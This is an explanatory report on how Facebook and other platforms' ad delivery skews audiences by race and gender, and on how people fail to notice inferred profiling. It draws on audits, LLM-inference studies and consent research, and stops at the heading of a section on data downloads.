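Skew can also arise when the predictions are equal, if other advertisers pay more to reach one of the groups. Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested this in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by running the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of viewers who were men fell from more than 55% with the smallest budgets to less than 45% with the largest. This is probably because women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them. The same could happen with ethnic groups, but the researchers ran this test only for gender.

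### Jobs and houses in 2019

In March 2019 the US housing department sued Facebook, alleging that its advertising system caused discrimination. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery software played a part. Within a week, Ali and colleagues published the first direct evidence that it could. They had spent about $8,500 on adverts, all with neutral targeting.

Facebook tells advertisers the gender, age and region of the people who see an advert, but not their race, so the researchers used region as a stand-in. They built a single audience from North Carolina's voter register, with White voters from some regions, such as Raleigh, and Black voters from others, such as Charlotte, and uploaded it to Facebook. A view in Raleigh then had to come from a White voter and a view in Charlotte from a Black voter. The researchers left out the roughly 10% of views that came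 from outside the chosen regions.

They ran three sets of adverts, and within each set the adverts went to the same audience, at the same time and with the same bidding strategy.

| Advert | Estimated share of viewers who were White |
|---|---|
| Top 30 albums | 45% |
| Top country albums | 80% |
| Top hip-hop albums | 13% |
| Jobs in the lumber industry | 72% |
| Jobs with taxi companies | 25% |
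| Luxury homes to rent | 27% |
| Cheap houses to buy | 49% |

The percentages mean little on their own. In the housing test, the researchers also ran a plain advert that linked to Google, and its audience was about as heavily Black as that of the luxury rentals. This may be because more of the Black voters were on Facebook that day, or because other advertisers were paying more to reach the White ones. Such conditions affected every advert in the set equally, so they don't explain why the adverts reached different audiences. The advert for cheap houses stood out from the plain one because its audience was more heavily White.

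The researchers ran every housing advert a second time with the regions swapped, so that the White voters came from Charlotte and the Black voters from Raleigh, but they didn't do this for the job adverts. If people around Raleigh were keener on forestry work than people around Charlotte, the lumber adverts would have looked racially skewed when the real difference was regional. This could explain a few points of the difference between lumber and taxi jobs, but it is hard to see how it could explain 47 points.

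Ali and colleagues could say only how their own lumber adverts reached people, not how lumber adverts in general do. They used the word "skew" rather than "discrimination" because a skewed audience is probably lawful for an advert about music or make-up, but may not be for one about jobs or housing.

### For-profit and public colleges

Facebook could argue that lumber work and taxi driving attract different people. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) reduced this problem by pairing adverts for things that are as similar as possible, in this case a for-profit college and a public one. In the United States, 25% of students at for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14% at public ones, and for-profit colleges have a history of targeting ethnic minorities in their marketing. If Meta's software had picked up this pattern,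 it would show the for-profit college's advert to more Black people.

The researchers chose colleges that offered online degrees, mostly accepted more than half their applicants, and had at least 5,000 students. They paired Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, with Colorado State University, where 7% are. The other pairs were American InterContinental University with Fort Hays State University, and Monroe College with Arizona State University. The two adverts in each pair had the same headline except for the college's name, and showed a campus or logo with no people. They ran at the same time for 24 hours, each with a budget of $50, to an audience of 15,000 Black and 15,000 White voters.

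The researchers worked out the race of the viewers from regions, as Ali and colleagues had done, and this time repeated every test with the regions swapped. They then calculated the skew as follows:

D = share of the for-profit advert's viewers who were Black − share of the public advert's viewers who were Black

If both shares are 60%, D is zero. We can't conclude anything about the advert from both shares being above half, because whatever raised them affected both. If they are 60% and 53%, D is 0.07, and the difference must come from how Meta treated the two adverts.

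It could still be chance, so the researchers divided D by its standard error, which shows how much D would vary by luck alone:

Z = D / √( s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s is the share of Black viewers across both adverts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who saw each one. The researchers counted a result as significant if Z was above 1.64. If Black viewers made up 52% of one advert's audience and 44% of the other's, Z would be 1.60 with 200 people in each audience, just below the threshold, and about 5 with 2,000 in each. In the researchers' tests, each sample had at least 1,500 people.

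In all six tests, the for-profit college's advert reached a larger share of Black viewers, and the difference was significant in five. For the first pair, which included Strayer, D was 0.07 in one of the two tests. The researchers then used images from the colleges' real adverts, where the for-profit colleges mostly showed Black faces and the public ones White faces. D rose to 0.11 for the same pair, and the skew was significant for all three pairs. That increase was partly due to the colleges' choice of pictures, not only to Meta.

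Another test used three private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny: DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser. Black people made up 52% of the viewers of DeVry's advert and 44% of the viewers of Colorado State's. The skew was in the same direction for all three private universities and statistically significant for two.

These differences are much smaller than the gap between lumber and taxi jobs, as you would expect from nearly identical adverts. They also come from only a few colleges, and the results varied more when the researchers used whole states instead of regions. In one case, the share of a for-profit advert's viewers who were Black rose from 52% to 70% when the researchers swapped Florida and North Carolina. Comparing two adverts in each test corrects for most of this variation, but the size of the skew remains uncertain.

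The design also can't rule out that Black voters knew the for-profit colleges better, and that Meta's software correctly predicted more clicks from them. Imana and colleagues tried to limit this by avoiding elite colleges and by choosing voters at random from states with no special tie to the colleges. But Black people would probably be more familiar with for-profit colleges that had long advertised to them, wherever they live.

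In the college example, the harm comes from being included in an advert's audience. Imana and colleagues cite research showing that students at for-profit colleges default on their loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. A Black user who sees more adverts for these colleges and fewer for public ones is offered worse options. A US lawsuit filed in 2025 makes the same complaint. Meta has a system to reduce skew in housing, job and credit adverts in the United States, but it does not cover education.

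### What has been tested in Britain

Dent collects examples of harm from Meta's advertising, many of them British. These examples are often presented together, but they are based on different kinds of evidence.

| Example | What it concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An advert for mechanics' jobs reached an audience that was 96% men, and one for nursery nurses 95% women | Gender | Test adverts in the UK, 2021 |
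| Only 3% of the people who saw an advert for jobs at Facebook were over 55, though nearly 20% of users were | Age | Investigation in the UK, 2021 |
| Gambling sites sent visitors' data to Meta without consent | Data sharing | Test of 150 sites |
| 20 NHS trusts had Meta's tracking code on their websites | Data sharing | Check of the websites |
| An advertiser could use an audience's language as a proxy for ethnicity | Ethnicity | Reasoning from the options on Meta's advertising page |
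| Lookalike audiences could single out an ethnic group | Ethnicity | Reasoning, supported by US tests |

Global Witness, a campaign group, placed the job adverts and linked them to real vacancies. Its only instruction to Facebook about who should see them was to choose the people most likely to click, so Facebook's software produced the split between men and women. *The Observer*'s tests of gambling and NHS sites show that Meta received sensitive data, but not what adverts people of different ethnic groups got as a result.

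None of the British tests in the report measured ethnicity, probably because it is harder to check. Facebook tells advertisers the gender and age of the people who see an advert, so anyone with a small budget can check for skew by either. Checking for skew by ethnicity requires a public list of people whose ethnicity is on record, and the British electoral register doesn't record it.

Dent found that advertisers could still choose an audience by language in Meta's restricted category for financial products, where they can't choose by age, gender or postcode. An advertiser who picked Urdu or Polish would reach an ethnically skewed audience, so the reasoning about language is sound in those cases. But language would be of little use for picking out Black Caribbean people, most of whom use Facebook in English. Dent's finding shows what an advertiser could do, but it isn't evidence that a British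 lender has done it.

Ad delivery in Britain is probably skewed by ethnicity, since it is skewed by gender there and by race in the United States. Meta's auction works the same way in both countries, and ethnic groups in Britain differ in what they read, watch and buy. But we can't estimate the size of any skew from these sources. The American figures don't apply to Britain because Black and White Americans differ in their habits in ways that depend on American history, including the history of for-profit colleges.

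### Does delivery only reflect what people want?

Platforms reply that the software does what users would want. In 2019 Facebook said it tried to show people "the ads that are most pertinent to them". Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes personalised adverts as a way to "unlock economic opportunity". If one group clicks on an advert more often than another, it seems reasonable to show it to that group more often.

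For some adverts, relevance is a good defence of uneven delivery. Ali and colleagues accept that the results for country and hip-hop albums might be the relevance system working as intended. People who like hip-hop see more adverts for it, the record company wastes less money, and those who miss the adverts lose very little.

That answer is weaker where the advert offers a job or a home, partly because the software acts before anyone in the audience has responded. Ali and colleagues showed this for gender. They took pictures that appeal stereotypically to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square but software could still read the picture. Among all US users, adverts with the masculine pictures reached an audience of about 58% men, and those with the feminine pictures about 44% men. Visible versions of the pictures produced the same split. Users couldn't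 have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook must have classified the images automatically and predicted who would be interested.

In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures on two adverts after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the gender split of each advert's audience had reversed, but men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

A platform can answer that its predictions reflect what users do, because they come from the past behaviour of millions of people. That is probably true, and the predictions may well be accurate on average. But outside auditors can see who received an advert and not the score that the software gave each person, so they can't tell whether Black users really were more likely to click on an advert for Strayer University.

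Even accurate predictions can cause problems. They apply a group's habits to people who may not share them, so a Black user who would love to work in forestry sees fewer forestry adverts because similar users ignored them. Past clicks also partly reflect past advertising. If for-profit colleges spent years advertising to Black people, Black people had more chances to click, and software that learns from those clicks will keep showing them the same adverts after the colleges stop targeting them. And people don't always benefit from the adverts they click on. Someone may click on an advert for an expensive college because nobody has shown them a cheaper one.

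The relevance argument is also hard to reconcile with another of Facebook's defences. In a US lawsuit, the company argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". If so, Facebook can't take credit for finding the people to whom an advert matters most.

Ali and colleagues suggest that platforms could switch off the predictions for some adverts and show them to a random sample of the audience, or list jobs and homes separately for people to search. Either change would make advertising less efficient for platforms and advertisers, who would pay to show adverts to more people who don't click.

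Meta has moved in the opposite direction. According to Dent, its Advantage+ tools replace most of the advertiser's manual choices with automatic ones and can show an advert to people outside the audience the advertiser picked. Who sees an advert then depends more on Meta's delivery system and less on the advertiser's targeting. When Ali and colleagues widened their audience from a few hundred thousand people to all US users, the gap between the masculine and feminine adverts grew from 4 percentage points to 14.

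## Why do people not notice, even when they know profiling exists?

Knowing that companies profile people does not help anyone spot it in a particular case. When Imana and colleagues ran college adverts on Facebook, the adverts for Strayer University reached a higher proportion of Black users than those for Colorado State. Each person saw an ordinary college advert, and nothing on the screen suggested that users of another ethnicity were more likely to see a different one.

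### Nobody sees the advert they missed

People notice unequal treatment by comparing their treatment with other people's. A customer in a shop can hear the price the assistant quotes to the next person, but online each person sees only their own screen. Sandra Wachter, who studies law and technology at Oxford, asks in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Public at risk of discrimination from online behavioural advertising* (2019), "how do I know that I am not seeing a job ad". Another advert fills the space, so the page has no gap.

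An experiment on gender shows how much comparison it takes to notice that groups are shown different adverts. *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising* describes a tool called AdFisher, which opened 1,000 fresh browsers and split them at random into two equal groups. It set the gender in Google's ad settings to male for one group and female for the other. All the browsers visited the same 100 job sites, then collected the adverts that Google placed on the *Times of India* website. A coaching service's advert promising high-paying executive jobs reached 402 of the 500 browsers set to male and 60 of the 500 set to female.

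That is an enormous difference, but a woman looking at one of those browsers would have had no sign of it. If she had compared screens with one man, about 70% of the time he would have had the advert and she would not. But people's adverts also differ because of age, browsing and chance, so she couldn't have known that gender was the reason. The researchers could tell because their browsers differed only in gender and each group had hundreds of them. Racial skews on Facebook can be much smaller, as in the Strayer tests, and detecting them takes even larger samples.

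The profiles people notice tend to be inaccurate. The Minnesota writer whom Facebook labelled African-American became curious because adverts for Black dating sites did not fit her. A Black woman with the same label and adverts would have had little reason to wonder. User complaints therefore probably over-represent mistakes and include almost no cases of exclusion.

### Details that look harmless one at a time

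People usually judge each thing on its own when deciding whether to share it. A model combines them all, so many weak clues can add up to a strong one, as they did with Facebook Likes.

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built a phone app called PRIVA-SEE to show people what a language model could infer about them. Participants gave the app access to their contacts, calendar, location and at least ten photos, and two freely available models drew inferences from this data and explained them. One photo showed the name of an Afro pick, a comb for Afro hair, and a model inferred a connection to African American culture. From the organisation names in someone's contact list, a model inferred that the person was probably a Mormon. Few people would think of a comb or a phone number as sensitive. The 465 participants, all in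 the United States, rated 49% of the inferences about them accurate and another 17% somewhat accurate, although the app analysed only ten photos per person.

A detail can also become more revealing after someone has shared it. Daniel Solove, a US law professor who has written about privacy for decades, gives the example of a photo in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*. A photo once revealed only what was in the frame, he writes, but now it often carries its time and location, and software is far better at identifying the people and places in it. A person who judged a picture harmless fifteen years ago may have been right at the time.

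In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their past conversations. Fifteen asked how the system could have known something. One woman, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said "Oh, my God, it knows." She hadn't expected her earlier conversations to lead to that inference, though she didn't think it was wrong or regret anything she had typed.

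### Can people predict what a chatbot could infer?

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can anticipate such inferences. PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers, and the study is about everything else a text reveals. In June and July 2025 the researchers recruited 240 US adults through Prolific, a site for paid research. More than 40% held a professional degree or doctorate, and 78% used a chatbot at least a few times a week.

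Each participant read four of 32 short, invented online comments. An LLM could infer one attribute of the writer from each comment. The attributes were age, sex, place of birth, current location, education, income, occupation and relationship status. Ethnicity was not among them, and the closest attribute to it was place of birth. For example, the model inferred that the writer of "Still make shakshuka like mom taught - taste of home" was born in Jerusalem.

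For each text, participants rated how likely an LLM was to infer each of the eight attributes, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They didn't know that only one was right. Each participant's score was the share of the four texts for which they rated the right attribute "likely" or "very likely". The mean score was 0.48. Only 8% of participants spotted the right attribute in all four texts, and 14% missed it in all four.

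Wang and colleagues compare the 0.48 with 0.40, the score that someone would get by choosing among the five answers at random. This makes the participants look slightly better than they were. Someone who tossed a coin between "likely" and "unlikely", and never chose the neutral answer, would have scored 0.50. Someone who answered "likely" every time would have scored a perfect 1. The researchers therefore also calculated a score that gave credit for ruling out the seven wrong attributes:

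weighted score = ½ × (1 if the person spotted the right attribute, otherwise 0) + ½ × (share of the other seven that the person ruled out)

The participants' mean weighted score was 0.58. Answering "likely" to everything, or "unlikely" to everything, would score 0.50, so the participants were only slightly able to tell what a text revealed.

Participants most often spotted location (67%) and least often occupation (21%). Fewer than half saw the risk for place of birth, and participants picked current location more often. They also suspected many inferences that the texts did not support.

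The researchers then told participants which attribute the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the text so that an LLM could no longer infer it. Even with this information, only 28% of their rewrites stopped a model from inferring the attribute. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded with 50%. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from chatbot messages, succeeded with 24% when it replaced them with placeholders and 12% when it replaced them with vaguer words. The Rescriber figures count only the texts in which it found something to remove.

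The successful rewrites changed the clue itself. The participant who turned "shakshuka" into a description of a tomato and egg dish prevented the inference. Another text began "MBA felt right", and a participant who cut the words about careers but kept "MBA" still revealed the writer's education. The researchers sorted 124 of the rewrites by method:

| Method | Share of rewrites that used it | Share of those that worked |
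|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving words out | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Making the text ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant information | 10% | 58% |

The last column overstates how well each method works, because the researchers deliberately picked about as many successful rewrites as failures. The comparison between methods is still useful. Rewording, the most popular method, was the least effective because it usually leaves the clue in the sentence.

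Real conditions are in some ways harder than this test, because nobody normally tells people which attribute to hide, and a chat history contains far more clues than one sentence. But the participants were reading about invented strangers, and people may take more care over their own messages. The use of strangers may also help explain why only 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four inferences they saw.

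Frequent chatbot users did no better than occasional ones, and neither age nor education made a detectable difference. Each participant had four texts, so the study could have missed a small effect. But it doesn't support the idea that using these systems every day teaches people what the systems can infer.

### Companies that people have never dealt with

Even someone who suspects an inference may not know which company made it. In 2024 the FTC sanctioned Gravy Analytics for collecting and selling location data without people's consent, and the data covered about a billion devices. Hackers later stole location records that came from thousands of apps, including Candy Crush and Tinder, as Radway and colleagues recount. Probably few of the people in those records had heard of Gravy Analytics.

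The phone's permission request is often the only time users are asked about their data. It covers raw data, such as photos or location, but not what a company might infer from it. Apple requires app developers to give a reason for the request, while Google does not. Neither company can check what happens to the data once it reaches the developer's servers.

People fill the gaps with their own explanations of how the system works, which researchers call folk models or folk theories. *Smart, Useful, Scary, Creepy* (2012) reports 48 interviews with non-technical users about online advertising. The interviewees were surprised that advertisers used their browsing history, yet assumed that advertisers collected more information than they actually did. They also misunderstood what advertising networks do, and judged a company's advertising by its other products. *Consumers Have Poor Understanding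 of Tracking Methods Used by Online Advertisers* (Ross, 2017) reports that two-thirds of the people Yaxing Yao and Yang Wang interviewed did not realise that outside companies track them from site to site.

Awareness of personalisation is probably widespread by now. Goray and Schoenebeck interviewed 21 Americans aged 10 to 17 for *Youths’ Perceptions of Data Collection in Online Advertising and Social Media*. The participants largely knew that what they did in an app shaped what it showed them, but they were less clear about location data and how long companies keep records.

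People who misunderstand how profiling works take the wrong precautions. Someone who thinks a news site picks its own adverts may avoid that site, but the same tracker follows them to the next one. Wang and colleagues cite research in which users thought of chatbots as something like a search engine or database. A person who believes this will sensibly leave out their name and address but see no reason to be careful about recipes, even though these can hint at their ethnicity.

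### Groups without a name

The Minnesota writer could object to her label because Facebook had given it a name she could read. Many systems sort people without using named labels. In the Facebook Likes study, none of the 100 numbers that described each user stood for ethnicity. Google's FLoC cohorts would have had only a number. Berke and Calacci could check them against race only because they had browsing records and reported race for thousands of households, which a user who knew only their own cohort's number would not have had.

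Named groups can have the same problem if the name describes something other than ethnicity or gender. Wachter's example is an interest in dogs, which might or might not correlate with gender. Only someone who knows the gender of the people in the group can find out.

The software that delivers adverts may not sort people into groups at all, and may only make predictions about one person and one advert. If a user asked the company running it which ethnicity it had recorded for them, the company could truthfully answer "none".

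### What expertise can and cannot remove

*How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, is the standard account of why such systems are hard to understand. It describes three sources of opacity: secrecy, a lack of technical literacy, and the way machine learning works at scale.

Companies keep their systems secret to protect them from competitors and from people who would game them. Even an expert programmer outside Meta can't read Meta's code. Outsiders can learn something by testing inputs and outputs, as AdFisher did, but that takes time, money and many accounts or browsers.

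One barrier is that most people can't read code or follow the statistics. Training removes this barrier, but only for those who receive it.

The opacity that comes from machine learning itself would remain even if a company published everything and every user were an engineer. A programmer writes the learning procedure, but the decision rule is a very large set of numerical weights learned from the data. One of Burrell's examples is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Anyone can print out its weights, but they don't correspond to the features people would mention, such as the loop in a 9. An advertising model is far larger, and its predictions change as new data arrives.

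An engineer at Meta who wanted to explain why one Black user saw an advert for Strayer University might be able to look up the auction and find that the advert won because the model predicted, say, a 1.1% chance of a click. She would find it harder to explain the 1.1%, because the model combined many signals and removing any one might barely change the prediction. To learn whether ethnicity mattered, she would have to know what the model would have predicted for the same person with a different ethnicity. There is no ethnicity field to change, and nobody can say which of the user's pages, friends and past clicks would have been different.

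Her expertise and access are much more useful for finding out whether the system treats groups differently than for explaining why it showed something to one person. If she knew the ethnicity of a million users, she could compare the average predictions for each group in an afternoon.

The AdFisher case shows that even the participants in an advertising system may know little about why adverts reach one group more than another. The researchers listed several possible causes, including the advertiser's targeting and stronger competition for women's attention, but could not tell which was responsible. Google told one newspaper that advertisers generally target women more, and told a magazine that advertisers can choose their audience. The president of the coaching firm said he wasn't sure why its adverts had gone so heavily to men, but suggested that its preference for experienced executives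 over 45 who earned more than $100,000 might have led the software to favour men.

### Why managing privacy choice by choice does not scale

Many privacy laws respond to these problems by giving people information and choices. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), Solove named this approach "privacy self-management" and argued that even sensible people cannot make it work.

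One obstacle is the number of companies that track people. Shen and colleagues found that 242 organisations tracked some part of the median American's browsing in a month. Spending ten minutes on each one's privacy policy and settings would take about 40 hours, and the policies would change afterwards. Solove compares a person armed with privacy rights to someone fighting an army with a dagger.

Even with more time, people would struggle to judge the risks of sharing data. Harm often comes from combining data that several companies collected over years, so no single decision to share looks dangerous. People can't weigh the possible harm without knowing how their data will be used later, and Solove points out that even experts can't predict that. One person's choices also affect what companies can infer about others.

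Solove would rather keep consent but give it less legal force. He acknowledges that banning certain uses of data outright would take the decision away from people who would have agreed to them. In an email quoted in Schneier on Security's *Dan Solove on Privacy Regulation* (2024), he calls most privacy consent "fictitious" and proposes duties for the organisations that rely on it.

Solove's point about experts also applies to regulators, who can't foresee every use of data either. But a regulator has to investigate a company's practice only once for all its users, while self-management requires each user to investigate it separately.

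### Do people know enough and accept the exchange?

Some commentators think users are happy to exchange personal data for free services. On this view, users know roughly what they give up and would behave differently if they cared more. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) sets out the evidence for this view before criticising it.

In a German experiment, people could buy a DVD from either of two nearly identical online shops. One charged a euro less but asked for date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for year of birth and favourite colour. Nearly all chose the cheaper shop, although 95% had said they were interested in protecting their personal information. In a study of Gmail, which scanned users' messages at the time, people rated the scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness. Only about 35% would pay for a service without it, and half of those would pay no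 more than $15 a year. In a study of phone apps, even people who had technical training and understood the risks well would not pay for privacy.

Some people are also not very concerned about profiling. *Reactions Regarding Online Discrimination and Ad Profiles* (Plane, 2017) found that 43% of participants were moderately or very concerned by scenarios of targeted advertising that included discrimination, so more than half were not. The ChatGPT users studied by Monteiro and colleagues were mostly curious about what the model had inferred, and their average comfort was 4 out of 5.

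Turow, Hennessy and Draper, in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), attribute this behaviour to resignation. More than half of the Americans they surveyed did not want to lose control of their information but believed they already had. Someone who believes this has little to lose by taking the discount. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don’t Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* reports that the share of resigned Americans rose from 58% in 2015 to 74% in a later survey, and that only 14% trusted companies to use their data with their interests in mind. The later survey, *Americans Can’t Consent To Companies’ Use Of Their Data*, covered 2,014 adults in autumn 2022, and Facebook funded it with an unrestricted grant.

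The surveys probably overstate how strongly people feel, because people can say they would like more control without giving anything up. In the Gmail study, few would pay much for it. But Solove argues that the purchases don't show how much people value privacy in general either. Someone who tells a DVD shop their income has judged only the risk of telling that shop.

Radway and colleagues' experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether people know enough. They asked participants how comfortable they would be giving a social media company access to their calendar, contacts, photos and location, before and after showing them what a model could infer about them. Comfort fell for all four kinds of data, most of all for photos, which suggests that people had not already understood what they would be giving away. Afterwards, 52% said they would change which permissions they gave to apps,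 and 28% said they would not. About a quarter of those who would not change said they were already careful.

The participants only stated intentions, minutes after an unsettling experience in a study about privacy, and may well have gone back to their old habits. The study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing any inferences. Still, the result suggests that many people had consented based on a mistaken idea of what they were giving away.

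The idea that people exchange their data for services fits ethnicity worse than most data. The DVD buyers could at least read what the shop was asking for, but no form mentions an inferred ethnicity. The inference may also mean that someone is never shown a job advert, and nobody can weigh an advert they don't know about against a free email account.

Some people knowingly accept inference, though only from certain companies. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants said they valued help with writing emails more than they minded the violation of personal boundaries, and that this had been a choice. On average, the 18 users rated their comfort with the chatbot company using the inferences at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on a user's behalf. When a chatbot carries adverts, as ChatGPT has begun to, the chatbot company is also the advertising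 business.

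## What do people learn from the settings and explanations platforms offer?

People can look in four places to find out what a platform has inferred about them. The first is Facebook's list of a user's ad preferences, where the Minnesota writer found her African-American label.

| Tool | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| List of inferred interests | Topics and categories linked to the user | Predictions that have no name |
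| "Why am I seeing this advert?" notice | Some of the advertiser's choices, such as age, country or an interest | Most of the platform's own reasons for picking this person |
| Data download | Records such as searches, likes and viewing history | The criteria behind each advert |
| Advert library | Adverts that ran on the platform, often with their reach by age, gender and place | The ethnicity of the people who saw them |

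Some of these tools take effort to find. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) recorded 210 labels, notices and controls that give users information about an algorithm's decisions in the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. A typical notice inside a menu took two taps to reach, one in the settings took four, and a policy page took five. Of the 67 items about advertising, 24 were visible beside the advert itself, and 17 linked to something a user could check, such as a history or an advert library. None offered a way to contest a decision. Apps differ by region and account, so these counts may not hold for every user, and Guo and Wei did not test whether the explanations were true.

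### What Facebook users found on their list

*Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In September 2018, Pew asked a representative sample of 963 adult Facebook users in the United States to open their own "Your ad preferences" page and answer questions about it. Of the users surveyed, 88% found categories listed for them, and 74% had not known that the list existed. The list described their interests at least somewhat accurately according to 59% of users, while 27% said that it did not, and 51% were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it.

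In a separate Pew survey a few months earlier, 84% of social media users thought a platform could easily work out their race or ethnicity. Most people did not know, however, that Facebook had a page where they might find such an inference.

Facebook had given 21% of the users a multicultural affinity label, the later name for ethnic affinity. The label was African American for 43% of these people, Hispanic for another 43%, and Asian American for 10%. Of those labelled, 60% said they had a strong affinity for the group, 57% said they belonged to it, and 39% said they did not. Only about 200 people had a label, so the 57% could be off by about seven percentage points either way.

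The survey shows how often a label fitted the person who had it, but not how many Black, Hispanic or Asian users had no label. Zang's test in North Carolina suggests there were many. Facebook withdrew the labels in 2020, so nobody can repeat the survey.

### Adverts that changed while the settings page did not

Google used to have a similar page, called Ad Settings. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, tested it with AdFisher, the tool used in the experiment on adverts for highly paid jobs. The set-up was the same, except that half of the 1,000 browsers first visited the 100 most popular websites about substance abuse while the other half waited.

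The Ad Settings page listed no interests for any of the browsers. But about 16% of the adverts shown to the first group were for Watershed Rehab, a drug and alcohol treatment centre, and the second group never received one. Datta and colleagues then tried websites about disability. Google added interests to the page this time, but none directly concerned disability. The browsers that had visited these sites received more than 1,000 adverts for mobility lifters and standing wheelchairs, and the comparison group received none.

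The likely cause is remarketing, in which an advertiser pays to reach people who have already visited its website. Watershed's site was among the 100. Google's software may therefore never have recorded an interest in addiction, and the page may have listed interests accurately but left out another reason for the adverts. The same could happen with ethnicity. Someone who visits a Nigerian church's website could start seeing its adverts without any entry about Nigeria or religion appearing on their page.

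The page did give people some control. The researchers had 1,000 browsers visit a dating site, then deleted the dating interest from half of them. The dating advert that best distinguished the groups reached 367 of the browsers that kept the interest and 33 of those that lost it. When they repeated the experiment two months later, the difference between the two groups' adverts was too small to rule out chance.

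Google replaced Ad Settings with My Ad Center in November 2022, so these results describe a page that no longer exists. According to *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023), the new page lists fewer interests than the old one. It also has a "recent ads" section, where users can check which topic an advertiser used to reach them. This is an improvement for adverts targeted by topic, but it wouldn't explain an advert that reached someone through an advertiser's list of past visitors.

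### One reason out of several

The notices attached to individual adverts are often vague. *Targeted and Troublesome* (2023) lists the reasons given by Google and Criteo, another advertising company, which include "Google's estimation of your interests" and "Your similarity to groups of people the advertiser is trying to reach". The listed reason closest to ethnicity is Google's estimate of the languages a person knows.

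Facebook's notices were more specific, and researchers could check them by buying adverts. For a study published in 2018, Oana Goga and her colleagues gave 35 volunteers a browser extension that saved the Facebook adverts they saw and the notices explaining them. The extension collected 26,173 different adverts. The team then bought its own adverts, aimed them at audiences that included the volunteers, and compared the notices with the criteria it had used.

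Each notice gave only one specific reason, even when the advertiser had chosen several targeting criteria. In an article that Stuff republished, Goga describes an advert aimed at people on an email list who were also interested in photography and in Facebook. The notice mentioned only the interest in Facebook. When an advert used two criteria of the same kind, the notice gave the one that more people shared. When the criteria were of different kinds, the notice gave the one that came first in this order: demographic traits, interests, customer lists, behaviours.

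This order could have hidden ethnic targeting, because Facebook had by then moved its affinity labels to the "Behaviors" menu. If the labels followed the same rule, an advert aimed at people with an African American affinity and an interest in music would have carried a notice about music. The notices also never mentioned exclusions, although the team tested only three. People who saw an advert that excluded Black users would not have learned this from the notice, and the excluded users would not have seen a notice.

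Some notices were misleading as well as incomplete. Quartz reported that the second part of the notice, which began with "There may be other reasons", could name a location even when the researchers hadn't chosen one.

Goga's team also checked the volunteers' ad preferences every day for five months. Facebook listed 247 attributes for the average volunteer and changed about 4% of them each day, but gave users no record of what it had removed. The list never included categories from data brokers, although these made up 45% of the ready-made options that Facebook offered US advertisers at the time. Facebook said it had left them out because it had not collected the data itself.

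### Notices when software picks the audience

Goga's experiments date from when advertisers entered their targeting criteria by hand. Meta's Advantage+ tools have since replaced most of those manual choices, so Facebook's notices have fewer of them to show. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) examined how this change affects the notices and "See less", a button for reducing adverts on a topic.

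In early 2024, researchers recruited 201 people and gave each one a topic, either parenting or body weight control. Of these, 74 marked "See less" for their topic, and a comparison group changed nothing. Participants sent in the adverts they had been shown in three rounds, about a week apart. To get enough relevant adverts to measure, the researchers asked the 141 people who had seen none on their topic to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers and WeightWatchers.

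| Topic | Group | Share of adverts on the topic, first round | Share in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | Marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting | Changed nothing | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight control | Marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight control | Changed nothing | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova call the control ineffective. However, people who used the button did better than those who didn't for both topics, and only 28 people used it for body weight control, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. There was also some evidence that the button worked less well for women aged 25 to 45 than for other people who asked to see fewer parenting adverts. If that holds for other topics, the control is weakest for the people Meta's software most strongly associates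 with a topic. The study did not include a topic linked to ethnicity.

The results for the notices are clearer. Castleman and Korolova looked at adverts for local services, such as property listings or health services in a particular town. In 67% of cases the notice gave only general criteria, such as being over 18 and living in the United States, although you would expect it to mention the place or something the user had done. The researchers think Advantage+ is a likely reason, but they couldn't confirm this because Meta doesn't reveal which adverts use it.

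In 2023 Meta also added a section about the user's own activity to its notices. But a specific reason isn't necessarily true. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of TikTok's explanations for recommended videos. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

### What is in a data download

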